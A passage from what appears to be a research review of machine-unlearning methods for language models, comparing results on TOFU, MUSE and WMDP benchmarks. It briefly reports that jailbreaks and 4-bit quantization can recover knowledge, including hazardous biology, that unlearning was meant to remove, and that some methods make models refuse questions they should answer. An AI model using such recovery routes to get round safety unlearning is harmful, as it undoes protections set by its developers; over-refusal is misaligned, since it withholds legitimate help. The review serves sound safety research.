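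The paper suggests that IDK+AP loses utility because it pushes the probability of fixed refusals too high, while IdkPO only has to raise a refusal's probability relative to the old answer's. Training briefly with IdkPO before IDK+AP preserved more utility while maintaining forgetting. This is one experiment on one pair of methods, and the paper doesn't present the sequence as a general recipe.

Storing a model in fewer bits can also reverse how methods rank on forgetting. On MUSE-Books, the NPO model scored 2.1 for knowledge of the forgotten books at full precision and the RMU model scored 24.4, so NPO seemed to have forgotten far more. At 4 bits, NPO's score rose to 30.3 and RMU's fell to 8.2, but RMU's score for retained knowledge also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. On WMDP, the same compression changed forgetting by no more than one point for either method.

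*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) runs RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama 3 and Zephyr, and adds a test that the older comparisons lack. Besides the usual WMDP and MMLU scores, it measures accuracy on a generated list of boundary questions and reports the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreaks achieves.

AltPO and IDK+AP are the only methods from the first table that appear in any of these three comparisons, which all leave out ReLearn, CiPO, NAUF, RULE, ASRU, LUNAR, ReVa and Attention Shifting.

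### Where the comparisons contradict the original papers

Mekala and colleagues found that NPO ruined most replies to forget questions, which was their main argument for AltPO. In the later comparison, however, NPO's utility was 0.99. Utility is a harmonic mean that includes fluency, so NPO's fluency score cannot have been poor. That score came from the same gibberish classifier that, in the earlier paper, had scored NPO's replies very differently from the reference model's.

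The most likely explanation is tuning, because Mekala and colleagues ignored readability when choosing NPO's settings, whereas Dorna and colleagues included fluency in the score they tuned for. Dorna and colleagues also used a much smaller model. The classifier can't detect an altered name or an invented fact, so NPO's replies may still have been false. But much of the gibberish that other papers attribute to the objective may come from how strongly the developers applied it.

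In its original paper, AltPO passed the forget quality test, which checks similarity to a retrained model, but it scored 0.06 on privacy in the later comparison. Forget quality depends on a ratio of two probabilities, while the privacy attacks mostly measure how predictable the forgotten text is. A model can match the retrained model's ratio even if unlearning has made both probabilities far too low.

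Yuan and colleagues reported that IDK+AP kept the model's utility on TOFU, but in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* it had the worst overall balance of forgetting and utility. Yuan and colleagues had already seen accuracy on short trivia questions fall by a third. Their main utility score relied on authors and facts from TOFU, so it probably missed some of the damage to the model's other abilities.

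RMU was the best all-round method on hazardous biology, but it had the lowest utility of the eight methods on TOFU. A model can easily tell WMDP's scientific papers from the Wikipedia text it has to keep, while the forget and retain sets in TOFU both contain the same kinds of question about invented authors. RMU scrambles the model's internal states, which probably does more damage when the two sets are similar.

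In some papers, IdkPO destroyed the model's utility on TOFU's 10% task. When Mekala and colleagues tuned it carefully, the model lost only about 5% of its utility. Dorna and colleagues also tuned it, and their smaller model lost about 5%. These results suggest that IdkPO is sensitive to tuning but can preserve most of a model's utility.

AltPO and RULE also did worse in some later papers than in the ones that introduced them.

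### Which trade-offs recur

The best-supported finding is that training a model to refuse leaves much of the targeted knowledge in place. Yuan and colleagues found this on TOFU by measuring the probabilities of answers the model was meant to forget, and Dorna and colleagues found it with other measures on a smaller model. Gu and colleagues and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* found the same with multiple-choice questions about biology. The last two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent, but the four papers cover different models and kinds of knowledge.

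Several teams also found that unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set. Maini and colleagues saw this with gradient difference on fictitious authors, and Jin and colleagues saw it with real celebrities. NAUF and RULE reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The exceptions are Attention Shifting and CiPO, after which accuracy on retain questions rose slightly. In each case, the evidence comes from the team that designed the method.

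In both RULE and ASRU, removing the boundary questions from training made the model refuse questions it should answer. Both methods use reinforcement learning, and each team tested its own method. The evidence that boundary questions help is weaker for ordinary refusal training, since swapping names in NAUF improved retention only slightly.

Other results each come from a single paper. Only Gu and colleagues have shown that changing internal states makes refusals steadier under a follow-up question, and only Mekala and colleagues have shown that several alternative answers work better than one. The finding that Attention Shifting left no hallucinations comes from one experiment by Tan and colleagues, at nearly the strongest setting.

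There is hardly any direct evidence for the trade-off between excessive refusal and hallucination. Tan and colleagues found that weaker suppression produced more hallucinations, and Balbastre and colleagues found that a reward that discouraged refusals made a model leak more of the forgotten facts. Both results concern questions about the forgotten material, not the knowledge a model should keep.
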